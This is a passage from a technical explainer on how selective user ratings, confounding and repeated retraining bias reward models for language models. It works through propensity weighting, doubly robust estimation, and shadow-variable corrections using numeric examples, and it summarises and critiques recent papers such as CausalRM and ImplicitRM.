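If a language model's only input is the prompt, the user can't confound the effect of its response once the analyst holds the exact prompt fixed. Developers can't do that in practice because few prompts recur word for word. A reward model has to generalize from one person's prompts to another's, so it matters that different people write different prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much this matters in two experiments. Every example in the experiments has a label, so they test confounding and overlap separately from the question of who rates.

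Text data cannot satisfy overlap in the literal sense, since most possible responses never occur. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar instead require overlap in features. If a response's reward depends only on qualities such as truthfulness and length, the data need only contain every combination of those qualities.

Their first experiment used UltraFeedback, a public data set in which each response has scores for several qualities. They defined the reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction-following, and labelled the response with the higher reward in each pair as better. They trained each reward model on the texts and labels of 15,000 pairs, without the scores, and varied how strongly the two qualities were correlated in the training pairs. They then tested the models on new pairs of the same kind, and on pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed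 instructions better.

| Correlation between the qualities in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Guessing would give 50%. Only conflicting pairs show how to weigh one quality against the other. Under a normal distribution, they make up half of all pairs when the correlation is 0, but only about one in seven when it is 0.9. Unlimited data would solve this problem, because some conflicting pairs always remain. The correlation in the full data set is 0.63, so the third row is close to what a developer would see in practice.

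The other experiment made the user's goal a confounder. It used Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which annotators judged responses to one set of prompts for helpfulness and responses to another set, designed to provoke bad behaviour, for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as the helpfulness of responses to the provocative prompts. These labels let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar vary how often a user's goal matched the type of prompt, from 50%, where the two are unrelated, to 100%, as in the original data.

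They compared three designs, all of which received the user's goal along with the text. The base model takes the goal as one more input. The multihead model builds a shared representation of the text and feeds it to a separate predictor for each goal. The adversarial model adds a network trained to predict the goal from that representation, while the representation is trained to make that prediction fail. This is meant to remove information about the type of prompt while keeping what affects the verdict.

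| Goal matches prompt type in training | Base, mismatched test pairs | Multihead, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Adversarial, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 60% | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% | 67.3% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 67.6% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 67.9% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

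The adversarial design helps as long as some mismatched examples remain. At 90% overlap between goal and prompt type, it is still three points better than the base model. At complete overlap, all three designs drop to between 53.5% and 54.9%, and the most elaborate one does worst. The data then contain no judgments of provocative prompts by people who care about helpfulness, so no architecture can learn how those people would judge them.

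The last column is more worrying for an operator because accuracy on matched pairs rises as confounding increases, from 66.3% to 68.4%. A developer who tests on a held-out part of an ordinary log gets matched pairs, so would see the reward model improve while its predictions for everyone else get worse.

The experiments are easier than a real log in one respect, because the models are given each user's goal, but harder in another. The value formula weights users by the prompts they actually write, so an error about experts' opinions of novices' questions doesn't affect the result if experts never ask those questions. The error does matter when the reward model applies the experts' taste for jargon to novices.

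### Retraining on the same kind of log

Evaluating one new policy is easier than searching for the best one, because a search favours responses that are rated too highly. Wang and colleagues present a method for evaluating a given policy when rewards are missing not at random, but leave learning an optimal policy to future work. Operators who retrain on user feedback repeat the search for the best policy each time they retrain.

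In the novice-expert example, suppose the old model gives the warm response 10% of the time. The operator fits a reward model to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, trains with the usual penalty, weighted at 1, for moving away from the starting model, and deploys the result. The operator then collects new ratings and repeats the process from the latest model. Each round multiplies the odds of a warm response by 3.1, the odds ratio among raters.

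| Round | Share of warm responses | Approval among raters | Satisfaction among all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 55% | 65% |
| 1 | 26% | 59% | 65% |
| 2 | 52% | 65% | 65% |
| 3 | 77% | 72% | 65% |
| 4 | 91% | 75% | 65% |

Four rounds raise approval by 20 points without satisfying any more users. Each round adds the same error to the last, even though the ratings are no more biased in the fourth round than in the first. If the operator instead trained the original model on the newest ratings each round, the share of warm responses would stay at 26%, which is still too high.

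Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found a similar contrast in real models. They gave small language models a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, then trained them repeatedly with direct preference optimisation, a method that adjusts a model using pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. In each cycle, the preferred responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. When training continued from the latest model, the trait grew in many runs, sometimes to an extreme. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the trait mostly stayed level or faded. No users took part, and the experiment assumes that people always prefer the newest model's style, so it shows the effect of a constant bias over many rounds but not whether real ratings contain one.

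Whether such a loop settles down depends on how strongly the model influences its own data. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, study one source of influence, while Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a general theory. Hardt assumes that the average outcome for an input x is αf\*(x) + βh(x). Here f\* is a stable signal, such as the quality of a video, h is the deployed model's prediction, and β measures how far the prediction shifts the outcome, for example because a platform promotes videos that it expects people to watch. Repeatedly fitting the predictor f by least squares, with a penalty of strength δ on large predictions, gives

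f(next) = [αf\* + βf(now)] / (1 + δ).

Unless they start at the fixed point, the predictions converge exactly when |β| < 1 + δ, and their limit is αf\*/(1 + δ − β). With α = 1, β = 0.5 and no penalty (δ = 0), they approach 2f\*, and the remaining error halves each round. With β = 1.5, they grow without limit unless the operator adds a penalty larger than 0.5.

Hardt also proves that a deployed model can change how often each input appears without affecting the fitted prediction, as long as no input disappears and the predictor is flexible enough to fit each input separately. For a chat log, this means that rating habits that depend only on the prompt and the response do little harm in large samples. But habits that depend on satisfaction or on unrecorded traits change the average verdict among raters for a given response. If that distortion is the same in every round, it becomes part of the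 stable signal, and retraining converges to what raters like rather than what all users like.

Törnberg and colleagues study users who choose between competing models. In an earlier experiment with people, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to pick Grok, and Democrats were more likely to pick Claude. To test how such sorting could affect models, they fine-tuned pairs of identical models on synthetic feedback based on opinion surveys. In each pair, one model's audience was 90% Democrats and the other's was 90% Republicans. On 160 new survey questions with large partisan gaps, the paired models chose different answers 12% to 41% of the time, depending on the model family. Some of these differences may be random variation between training runs, but in every run they leaned in the expected political direction.

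In a further test with one small model, raising the number of simulated users per question from 10 to 50 increased disagreement from 21% to 33%, because more data made each model fit its own audience better. Replacing separate feedback with feedback from the whole survey population cut disagreement from 32% to 4%. The team ran each condition only once, and the 90–10 split is a stress test, not an estimate of today's market. Still, the experiment shows how a policy change can alter P(x, u), the mix of users and prompts that the value formula holds fixed.

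Retraining also reduces overlap. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) explains that only recommended items receive feedback in these systems, so adding that feedback to the training data makes all other items more under-represented, and adding it to the test data reinforces bias in the evaluation. By the fourth round in the table above, 10,000 conversations would contain about 17 ratings of plain responses, so an operator who began to suspect the warm tone would have little to compare it with.

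Meta's AI characters went through 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, and for one of them a reward model's scores failed to predict engagement. A reward model trained on user traffic scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, while one trained on internal traffic did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the reward model, whose labels came mainly from annotators, so the case is not evidence of selection by raters. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. That limit may catch a model that changes too much at once, but it would miss the drift toward warm responses, because the new model's win rate in the four rounds would be between 57% and 63% even if the reward model always scored warm responses above plain ones and split ties evenly.

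## Corrections when recorded variables explain who rates

In the novice-expert test, the warm response got 25 points more approval than the plain one, although both satisfied 65% of users. An operator can remove this error if the log records user type, because the prompt X, the response A and the recorded variables C then d-separate satisfaction from whether a user rates.

### Groups, weights and predictions

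The simplest correction is stratification, the method used in the subscription example, which averages the groups' approval rates using each group's share of all conversations. For a fixed prompt, the satisfaction that response a would produce if everyone received it is

V(a) = Σ P(c) · P(R = 1 | a, c, S = 1),

summed over the groups c. For the plain response, 45 of 50 novice raters and 60 of 150 expert raters approve, which gives 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%. For the warm response the counts are 135 of 150 and 20 of 50. These are the same two rates, so the estimate is again 65% and the apparent gain disappears. The correction costs little precision here, since the standard error of the difference rises only from 4.6 to 4.7 points.

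Inverse-propensity weighting reaches the same result one rating at a time. The propensity e(x, a, c) is the probability that a conversation gets rated, given its prompt, response and recorded variables. If 1% of similar conversations get rated, each rating stands for 100 conversations and receives a weight of 100. Over the n conversations that received response a,

V(a) ≈ (1/n) Σ S · R / e(x, a, c).

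| | Propensity | Weight per rating | Weighted thumbs up | Weighted thumbs down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain response, novices | 1% | 100 | 4,500 | 500 |
| Plain response, experts | 3% | 33.3 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Warm response, novices | 3% | 33.3 | 4,500 | 500 |
| Warm response, experts | 1% | 100 | 2,000 | 3,000 |

Each response gets 6,500 weighted thumbs up out of 10,000. The method works because, among conversations of the same kind, S/e averages 1 and whether the user rates is unrelated to satisfaction. The weights therefore leave the average of R unchanged.

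The log records S for every conversation, so the operator can estimate the propensity from the whole log, for example with a logistic regression. If the operator uses each group's observed rating rate as the propensity, weighting and stratification give identical answers. A regression becomes useful when C contains so many variables that most groups have no ratings.

Morandi and Viswanathan tested weighting by topic in simulations. Weighting cut the error from 2.5 points to 0.2 when topic alone determined how often people rated, but it left an error of 25 points when dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to rate. The researchers assigned topics using software that clusters prompts by meaning, and they dropped the 49% of conversations that fell outside every cluster. An operator who did the same would measure satisfaction only in the remaining 51% of conversations.

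An analyst can check a propensity model against actual rating rates, but a good fit doesn't show that C explains who rates. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) provides a rare comparison with a known answer. It examines a score for how faithful a language model's written reasoning is, computed only on problems the model solved correctly. Weighting each solved problem by the inverse of its chance of being solved, given the number of steps, produced a score of 56.4%, compared with 50.7% on all problems. The weights had removed less than a quarter of the error. No weight exceeded 3.83, so extreme weights can't explain the failure.

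The doubly robust estimator combines a propensity model with a prediction model. The operator fits m(x, a, c), the predicted chance of satisfaction, to the rated conversations and applies it to all of them. The weighted ratings then correct the average error of the predictions:

V(a) ≈ (1/n) Σ [ m(x, a, c) + S · (R − m(x, a, c)) / e(x, a, c) ].

In large samples, the estimate is right if either the prediction model or the propensity model is right. Suppose the prediction model wrongly predicts 80% approval for everyone who sees the plain response. With the true propensities, the correction averages −15 points and the estimate is 65%. If the predictions are instead right, at 90% for novices and 40% for experts, but the operator wrongly assumes that everyone rates 2% of the time, the raters' prediction errors average to zero within each group. The correction is then zero and the estimate is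 still 65%. With both mistakes, the estimate is 52.5%, the same as the raw approval rate.

The second model gives limited protection against error, because both models use the same recorded variables. If C leaves out expertise, the propensities and the predictions are both wrong.

A language model acting as a judge can also supply the predictions. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) combines the judge's predictions with human comparisons, and weights each human comparison by the inverse of the probability that the system selected that pair of models. It multiplies the judge's predictions by a factor tuned for each pair. In simulations, the average factor approached one for a perfect judge and zero for an uninformative one. In large samples, adding the judge never raises the estimator's total variance.

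### Using old ratings to judge a new policy

To predict how a new model π′ would do from ratings of the old model π, the operator multiplies each rating by a second weight, the policy ratio:

V(π′) ≈ (1/n) Σ π′(a | x)/π(a | x) · S · R / e(x, a, c).

The ratio corrects for how often each response appears, and 1/e corrects for how often users rate it. Multiplying the two can give a very large weight to a response that the old model rarely gave and users rarely rate. Suppose the old model gives the warm response 10% of the time and the new model gives it 90% of the time. The operator gets 200 ratings from 10,000 conversations, half with novices and half with experts.

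| | Ratings | Policy ratio | 1/e | Weight per rating | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm response, novices | 15 | 9 | 33.3 | 300 | 45% |
| Warm response, experts | 5 | 9 | 100 | 900 | 45% |
| Plain response, novices | 45 | 0.11 | 100 | 11 | 5% |
| Plain response, experts | 135 | 0.11 | 33.3 | 3.7 | 5% |

The estimate is right on average, but five experts carry 45% of the weight. A common summary of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each rating. Here it is about 18, so the 200 ratings are roughly as informative as 18 equally weighted ones, and the standard error is about 12 points. The doubly robust version is

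V(π′) ≈ (1/n) Σ [ Σ π′(a′ | x) · m(x, a′, c) + π′(a | x)/π(a | x) · S · (R − m(x, a, c)) / e(x, a, c) ],

where the inner sum covers every response a′ the new model might give. In practice, the operator samples some responses from the new model and averages their predictions. Even if m is exactly right for both types of user, the standard error falls only to about 10.5 points, because people of the same type still differ in their verdicts.

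The ratio causes more trouble with real text than with two fixed responses. A language model writes one token, or short piece of text, at a time, and its probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for each token. If the new model makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, the ratio for the whole response is about 17,000. Operators can avoid this by comparing how often the models produce broad categories of response, such as warm and plain. This works only if the categories capture everything about the responses that matters to users.

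Small propensities inflate the variance even without a change of policy. With n conversations, a group with share p, satisfaction q and propensity e adds about

p · q(1 − q) / (n · e)

to the variance of the corrected estimate, so halving the group's rating rate doubles its contribution. Suppose that in a million conversations, 90% of users rate 1% of the time and are satisfied 70% of the time. The other 10% rate once in 10,000 conversations and are satisfied 40% of the time. The operator gets 9,000 ratings from the first group and ten from the second. The standard error is 1.6 points, and those ten ratings account for 93% of the variance.

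A common remedy is clipping, which means treating every propensity below some limit as if it were equal to the limit. With a limit of 0.1%, and weights rescaled to sum to one, the rare raters carry 1.1% of the weight instead of 10%. The standard error falls to 0.5 points, but the estimate is 2.7 points too high. If the rare raters were satisfied 65% of the time instead of 40%, the bias would be only about 0.4 points and clipping would be worthwhile, but the operator can hardly tell those two rates apart with ten ratings. A doubly robust estimate for a group that never rates depends entirely on predictions learned from other people.

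### Which variables to adjust for

Putting every column of the log into C is not always safe, because a variable that the response affects can introduce bias where there was none. Conversation length is a typical example. Suppose a response satisfies 60% of users, and half of all users have time to spare, independently of whether they are satisfied. Users with time to spare rate 4% of responses, and busy users rate 1%. A conversation ends quickly only if the user is both satisfied and busy, since dissatisfied users ask again and users with time to spare keep chatting.

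| | Conversations | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | Approval among raters | True satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3,000 | 30 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Long | 7,000 | 120 | 100 | 54.5% | 42.9% |
| All | 10,000 | 150 | 100 | 60% | 60% |

The raw approval rate is correct. Stratifying by length gives 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 54.5% = 68%, which is 8 points too high. Busy users in long conversations are all dissatisfied, and busy users seldom rate, so the ratings of long conversations contain too few complaints. Length is a collider on the path R → L ← T → S, where R is satisfaction, L is length, T is spare time and S is rating, so adjusting for length opens the path. The test from Bareinboim and colleagues uses only recorded causes of the prompt, the response, satisfaction or rating. It would have excluded length, which causes none of them.

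Length does belong in C if it affects who rates, for instance because the app asks for feedback only after several turns. The path R → L → S then stays open until the operator adjusts for length. (If spare time also affects both length and rating, as before, adjusting for length alone closes one path and opens another, so the operator needs to record spare time too.) As with requests to regenerate an answer, the operator also has to allow for the new model changing how long conversations last. The formula Hafer and Marx derive for such variables becomes, for a change of policy,

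V(π′) = Σ P(x, c) · π′(a | x) · P(l | x, a, c) · P(R = 1 | x, a, c, l, S = 1),

where C now holds only traits that precede the response, and the sum also runs over lengths l. The third factor, the chance that response a leads to a conversation of length l, comes from all conversations in which a appeared.

Weighting accounts for the new mix of lengths without a separate step, because the policy ratio also adjusts that mix. But if the new model will also write the follow-up turns, the ratios for every turn have to be multiplied together, so five turns with a ratio of 2 each give a weight of 32.

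Variables that affect only whether users rate are best left out of the correction. Suppose half of 10,000 users see large buttons and rate 4% of the time, while the other half see small ones and rate 0.5% of the time. If the buttons were assigned at random, the 225 ratings are already unbiased, and weighting them by button size would reduce their effective sample size to 89. Variables that affect only satisfaction are harmless, and including them in the prediction model makes a doubly robust estimate more precise.

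Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, likewise exclude variables that the response affects when they adjust preference training for recorded confounders. These confounders include whether annotators were judging helpfulness or harmlessness, and which of 18 Reddit communities a vote came from. Every example has a label, so the method addresses confounding, not missing ratings.

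Two details of the method make it a doubtful choice for feedback logs. When there are few contexts, Le and colleagues weight them equally, but average satisfaction depends on how common each context is. Their training algorithm also pairs each label with every context, including contexts in which nobody gave that label. A model trained this way seems unlikely to learn that people in different contexts judge differently.

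### Weighting in recommender systems

Propensity weighting came to reward models from recommender systems. In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) compared recommending a film to giving a patient a drug, because in both cases the outcome is known for only a few of the possible pairings. They tested the method on film ratings. They knew every rating but revealed only 5% of them, mostly high ones. One set of predictions mistook some one-star films for five-star films, and another made the same number of these mistakes with four-star films.

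| | True average error | Average over revealed ratings | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-star films mistaken for five | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Four-star films mistaken for five | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The unweighted average prefers the worse predictions because one-star ratings rarely appear in the sample.

Schnabel and colleagues also weighted the training loss and tested the resulting models on randomly assigned items. The mean squared error fell from 1.891 to 0.989 on Yahoo's songs and from 1.202 to 1.093, or 9%, on the Coat data. Only the Coat correction relied on recorded variables alone, such as users' age and the type of coat. The team let the Yahoo propensities depend on the rating itself, which required a small sample of ratings for random songs. The larger gain on Yahoo is therefore not evidence that recorded variables are enough to correct selection bias. The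 two data sets also differ in other ways.

Their error analysis is still a good guide in practice. If the operator uses a propensity ê instead of the true e, each term of the estimate is off by a factor of e/ê, so underestimating a small propensity causes the largest errors. They also recommend dividing by the sum of the weights instead of n, which adds a small bias but usually reduces the variance.

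A doubly robust training method for recommenders followed in 2019. *StableDR* (2022) is designed to make such training more stable, and *Multiple Robust Learning for Recommendation* (2022) allows several candidate models for propensities and predictions. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) keeps the basic weighted loss but accounts for several factors that determine who rates what.

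### CausalRM

Two methods from 2026 apply these ideas to reward models. *CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains on feedback such as clicks, copies and upvotes. The paper identifies two problems with this feedback. The recorded feedback sometimes does not match what the user thought, and users mostly give feedback on responses they feel strongly about. CausalRM addresses the first problem with a noise-aware loss, which models how errors enter the record, and the second by weighting each example by the inverse of the probability that a user gives feedback on that response.

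Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, a later method from an overlapping team, give a loss that shows how a correction for noise can work. Let μ be the chance that a satisfied user's feedback is recorded as negative, and ν the chance that a dissatisfied user's feedback is recorded as positive. Let ℓ₁ be the reward model's loss on an example if the user was satisfied, and ℓ₀ its loss if the user was dissatisfied. The corrected losses are

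positive record: [(1 − ν)ℓ₁ − μℓ₀] / (1 − μ − ν)

negative record: [(1 − μ)ℓ₀ − νℓ₁] / (1 − μ − ν).

If μ + ν is below 1 and both rates are correct, the corrected loss equals the true loss on average. In the earlier example of a slow connection, 750 of 1,000 users were satisfied, but a fifth of those pressed thumbs-down, giving 600 thumbs-up and 400 thumbs-down. Here μ is 0.2 and ν is 0, so each thumbs-up counts as 1.25 satisfied users and −0.25 dissatisfied ones, and each thumbs-down counts as one dissatisfied user. The totals are 750 satisfied and 250 dissatisfied users, which match the true counts.

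The rates are hard to find. Pan and colleagues note that noisy feedback alone generally can't determine them if they vary from one example to the next, so CleanRM uses a small set of verified labels. What counts as noise also depends on the aim. In one of their examples, some annotators prefer an empathetic reply, while the assumed true preference is for a practical one. For an operator who wants to measure user satisfaction, that is a real difference in taste, and correcting it away would be a mistake.

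CausalRM's weights solve a narrower problem than its description of users suggests. If the chance of feedback depends only on the prompt and the response, the approval rate among raters is already correct for each response, as the d-separation test showed. Weighting then changes which responses the reward model fits most closely, which helps a model too simple to fit them all but makes little difference to a flexible one with plenty of data. If strength of feeling affects whether people who read the same response rate it, the chance of feedback depends on satisfaction itself, and weights based on the text don't correct for that.

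On test data, Wang and colleagues report mean absolute errors of 0.27 on HelpSteer, 0.225 on UltraFeedback and 0.119 on PKU-SafeRLHF. These public datasets have a quality or safety score for every response, so experiments have to simulate which feedback is missing. Models trained with CausalRM's rewards also improved by 49.2% and 32.7% on the safety tests WildGuardMix and HarmBench. These improvements are evidence that better rewards lead to safer models, but they don't show that the weights would correct for real users' choices about whether to give feedback.

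### Learning from copies alone

Hearts, copies and clicks have no negative counterpart. Search engines have the same problem, and *Model-based Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2022) states the usual assumption that people click a result exactly when they have looked at it and find it relevant. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (2019) points out that items without a click are ambiguous in recommender systems, and uncopied answers in a chat log are ambiguous in the same way.

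ImplicitRM, Wang and colleagues' method for copies and similar signals, sorts conversations into four groups, only one of which produces a copy.

| | Would act on a good answer (S = 1) | Would not act (S = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied (R = 1) | Copy | No copy |
| Dissatisfied (R = 0) | No copy | No copy |

Let q be the model's current estimate of the chance that a given response to a given prompt satisfies the user, and t its estimate of the chance that the user is disposed to act. If nobody copied the response, the chance that the user was satisfied anyway is

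w = q(1 − t) / (1 − qt).

With q at 60% and t at 50%, w is 43%. For a copied response, w is 1. ImplicitRM trains the reward model by minimising

−(1/n) Σ [ w · log q + (1 − w) · log(1 − q) ],

so an uncopied response counts partly as a success and partly as a failure. A matching loss trains t. Each training step computes the group probabilities from the current estimates, holds them fixed, and updates q and t. The naive method sets w to 0 for every uncopied response.

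Wang and colleagues simulated copies on the same three public collections and measured how much of the variation in the true labels the reward model's predictions explained (R²).

| | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive method | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Best competing method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM without the satisfied but passive group | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
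| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Ordinary weighting helps little because it still treats uncopied responses as failures. ImplicitRM does best on all three collections. The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on rewards learned from the safety collection. It scored 0.93 on HarmBench with ImplicitRM and 0.84 with the naive method.

Removing the satisfied but passive group, as in the fourth row of the table, sets w to 0 for every uncopied response, which turns the reward model's loss into the naive one. This version should therefore perform like the naive method, but its R² on UltraFeedback is 0.45, compared with 0.15 for the naive method. Some other difference in training, perhaps in the tuning, seems to account for most of the gap between ImplicitRM and the naive method. The four groups may account only for the rise from 0.45 to ImplicitRM's 0.52.

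### Is ImplicitRM unbiased?

Wang and colleagues prove that their loss is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones. But anyone who knew the true probabilities would already know how many users were satisfied. In general, training on copies can't recover these probabilities, because copies determine only the product of q and t.

Suppose 30% of readers copy a factual answer and 3% copy a reply in an open-ended chat. Here are two explanations.

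| | Factual answer: satisfied | Factual answer: would act | Chat reply: satisfied | Chat reply: would act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good, but people rarely copy chat | 60% | 50% | 60% | 5% |
| People act equally often, but the chat reply is bad | 60% | 50% | 6% | 50% |

Both solutions fit the log perfectly, however many readers there are. ImplicitRM's training can't distinguish them either. Whenever q times t equals the observed copy rate, the average of w over copied and uncopied responses is exactly q, so training leaves the estimate unchanged. The naive solution, with t at 100% and q at 30% for the factual answer, also meets this condition. Which solution training reaches depends on where it starts and on what the network can easily represent.

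The split into q and t also assumes that satisfaction and the disposition to act are independent, given the prompt and the response. The team's simulation violates this assumption because satisfied users act with probability 1 and dissatisfied users with probability 0.5. The violation does little harm by itself, because a dissatisfied user leaves no copy either way, so one can read t as the chance that a satisfied user acts.

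A larger concern is that the simulation leaves out the selection that the method is meant to correct. After drawing the actions, the team randomly hides or restores copies until a chosen share of satisfied cases shows one. Every satisfied case then has the same chance of showing a copy, whatever the text. But Wang and colleagues themselves argue that real users copy factual answers far more often than chat. Performance drops when they freeze the estimate of t, which they cite as evidence that propensities vary, but a frozen estimate can be wrong even if the true value is the same everywhere.

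A constant chance of copying also makes the problem easier. If some responses satisfy every reader, the highest copy rate in the data equals t, and dividing any other response's copy rate by t gives its q. With real users, this calculation would understate satisfaction with open-ended chat.

The two factors can be separated only if something in the data changes one but not the other. In search data, this happens when the same result appears at different positions on the page, because position affects whether people look at a result but not whether it is relevant. *Identifiability Matters* (2023) shows that such overlaps must link all the data together, and that even large real-world data sets can fail this condition. When a data set meets it, clicks determine relevance only up to a common factor. A chatbot operator could randomly vary how prominent the copy button is, but if that multiplied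 t by the same amount for every response, both explanations would still fit the factual answer and the chat reply.

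## Corrections when satisfaction itself drives rating

When satisfaction (R) affects whether a user rates (S), the weights and groupings described above can't remove the bias, but using one extra variable sometimes can. This variable may be a shadow variable, which reflects satisfaction and has no separate link to rating, or an instrument, which affects rating and has no link to satisfaction.

### Shadow variables

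The log must contain a shadow variable Z for every conversation, rated or not. Z must also meet two conditions, which an analyst can state in terms of d-separation.

- **Exclusion:** the prompt X, the response A, the recorded traits C and satisfaction R together d-separate Z from S. If we already know how satisfied a user was, Z gives no further clue about whether that user rated.
- **Relevance:** X, A and C do not d-separate Z from R. Among similar people who saw the same response, Z still differs between the satisfied and the dissatisfied.

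*Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random* (Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng, 2015) gives an example from a study of children's mental health in Connecticut. The researchers wanted teachers' assessments, but some teachers didn't provide one, possibly because of what they thought of the child. Every child had a report from a parent, which probably agrees with the teacher's opinion to some degree and is unlikely to affect whether a teacher with a given opinion replies.

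The shadow variable has to come from something the user does. A score from a language model that reads only the prompt and the response won't work. That score is fixed once we fix X and A, so it is the same for satisfied and dissatisfied readers of a response.

### The next message

Suppose Z is 1 if the user's next message starts a new task, and 0 otherwise, such as when the user complains, rephrases the question or leaves. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) uses a similar signal, counting it as positive feedback when a user simply moves on to the next stage.

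Among raters, 60% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users move on to a new task. Across all conversations, 50% do. If exclusion holds, silent users behave like equally satisfied raters, so the 60% and the 10% apply to everyone. With q as the share of all users who are satisfied,

0.5 = 0.6q + 0.1(1 − q),

which gives q = 80%.

This is enough to tell apart the two worlds with identical rating logs.

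| Per million conversations | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 80% | 33.3% |
| Thumbs up, moved on | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Thumbs up, did not move on | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| Thumbs down, moved on | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Thumbs down, did not move on | 14,400 | 14,400 |
| All users who moved on | 50% | 27% |

The rated conversations still match exactly, but among the unrated ones, far more people move on in World 1. The rating rates also follow. In World 1, users are satisfied in 80% of all conversations and give a thumbs up in 0.8%, so 1% of satisfied users rate.

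Earlier, the log contained two independent numbers and the problem had three unknowns. The next message adds two unknowns, the 60% and the 10%, but it also adds three numbers to the log, which are how often people move on after a thumbs-up, after a thumbs-down and after no rating. There are now five equations for five unknowns, and Miao and colleagues confirm that the solution is unique if exclusion and relevance hold. With no equation left over to check the assumptions, the log would be inconsistent with them only in extreme cases, for instance if 65% of all users moved on, which no value of q can produce.

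Applying the averaging formula from the subscription example, with the next message as one more recorded variable, gives the wrong answer. Among raters, 75% of those who moved on were satisfied, compared with 18% of the others, and weighting these equally gives an incorrect estimate of 47%. The formula fails because selection distorts the satisfaction rate at a given value of Z. Under exclusion, selection doesn't distort the distribution of Z at a given level of satisfaction, so the calculation has to start from that distribution.

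### Completeness

Relevance is enough when satisfaction and the shadow variable both have two values. With finer scales, Z must also vary with satisfaction in enough different ways. Wei and colleagues express this condition, called completeness, as the rank of a matrix. For a fixed prompt and response, the matrix has a row for each value of Z and a column for each value of R, and its entries are the probabilities P(Z = z | R = r). In the example it is

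| | Satisfied | Dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Moves on | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Does not move on | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The observed shares of Z are a weighted average of the columns, with the unknown shares of R as the weights. These weights are unique if no column is a linear combination of the others, that is, if the matrix's rank equals the number of values of R. When R has two values, the two columns only need to differ.

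Suppose users can also be neutral, and 35% of neutral users move on. If 40% of all users move on, the users might be 60% satisfied and 40% dissatisfied, or 20% satisfied and 80% neutral. Both mixtures fit that figure because a matrix with two rows can't have rank three. A five-star scale therefore needs a shadow variable with at least five values. For a continuous outcome, a binary shadow variable is never enough without further assumptions, according to *On Varieties of Doubly Robust Estimators Under Missingness Not at Random* (2015).

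A causal graph shows which arrows are absent but not the rank of this matrix. *Discussion of "Causal and counterfactual views of missing data models"* (2025) makes the more general point that the shadow conditions identify an average only with a further assumption, such as the existence of a bridge function.

### Bridge functions and weights

A bridge function b replaces a missing rating with a number that is right on average. It depends on the prompt, the response and Z, and it satisfies

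E[b(x, a, Z) | R = r, x, a] = r.

In the example, b must average 1 among satisfied users and 0 among dissatisfied ones:

0.6 × b(moves on) + 0.4 × b(does not) = 1

0.1 × b(moves on) + 0.9 × b(does not) = 0.

The solution is 1.8 for users who move on and −0.2 for those who don't. These values make no sense as predictions for one person, but their average over all conversations is 0.5 × 1.8 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 80%. To estimate the value of a new policy, the operator can keep the real ratings and fill the gaps with b:

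V(π′) ≈ (1/n) Σ π′(a | x)/π(a | x) · [S · R + (1 − S) · b(x, a, Z)].

This formula doesn't use the rating propensity, but it still uses the policy ratio, with all its problems for long texts. Since few prompts recur, the operator also has to fit b across many prompts and rely on it to generalise.

The other approach is to weight the ratings, using a propensity that depends on satisfaction. Suppose each thumbs-up stands for w₁ conversations and each thumbs-down for w₀. The weighted ratings must add up to all million conversations, and the weighted ratings from people who moved on must add up to the 500,000 conversations in which people did:

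8,000w₁ + 16,000w₀ = 1,000,000

4,800w₁ + 1,600w₀ = 500,000.

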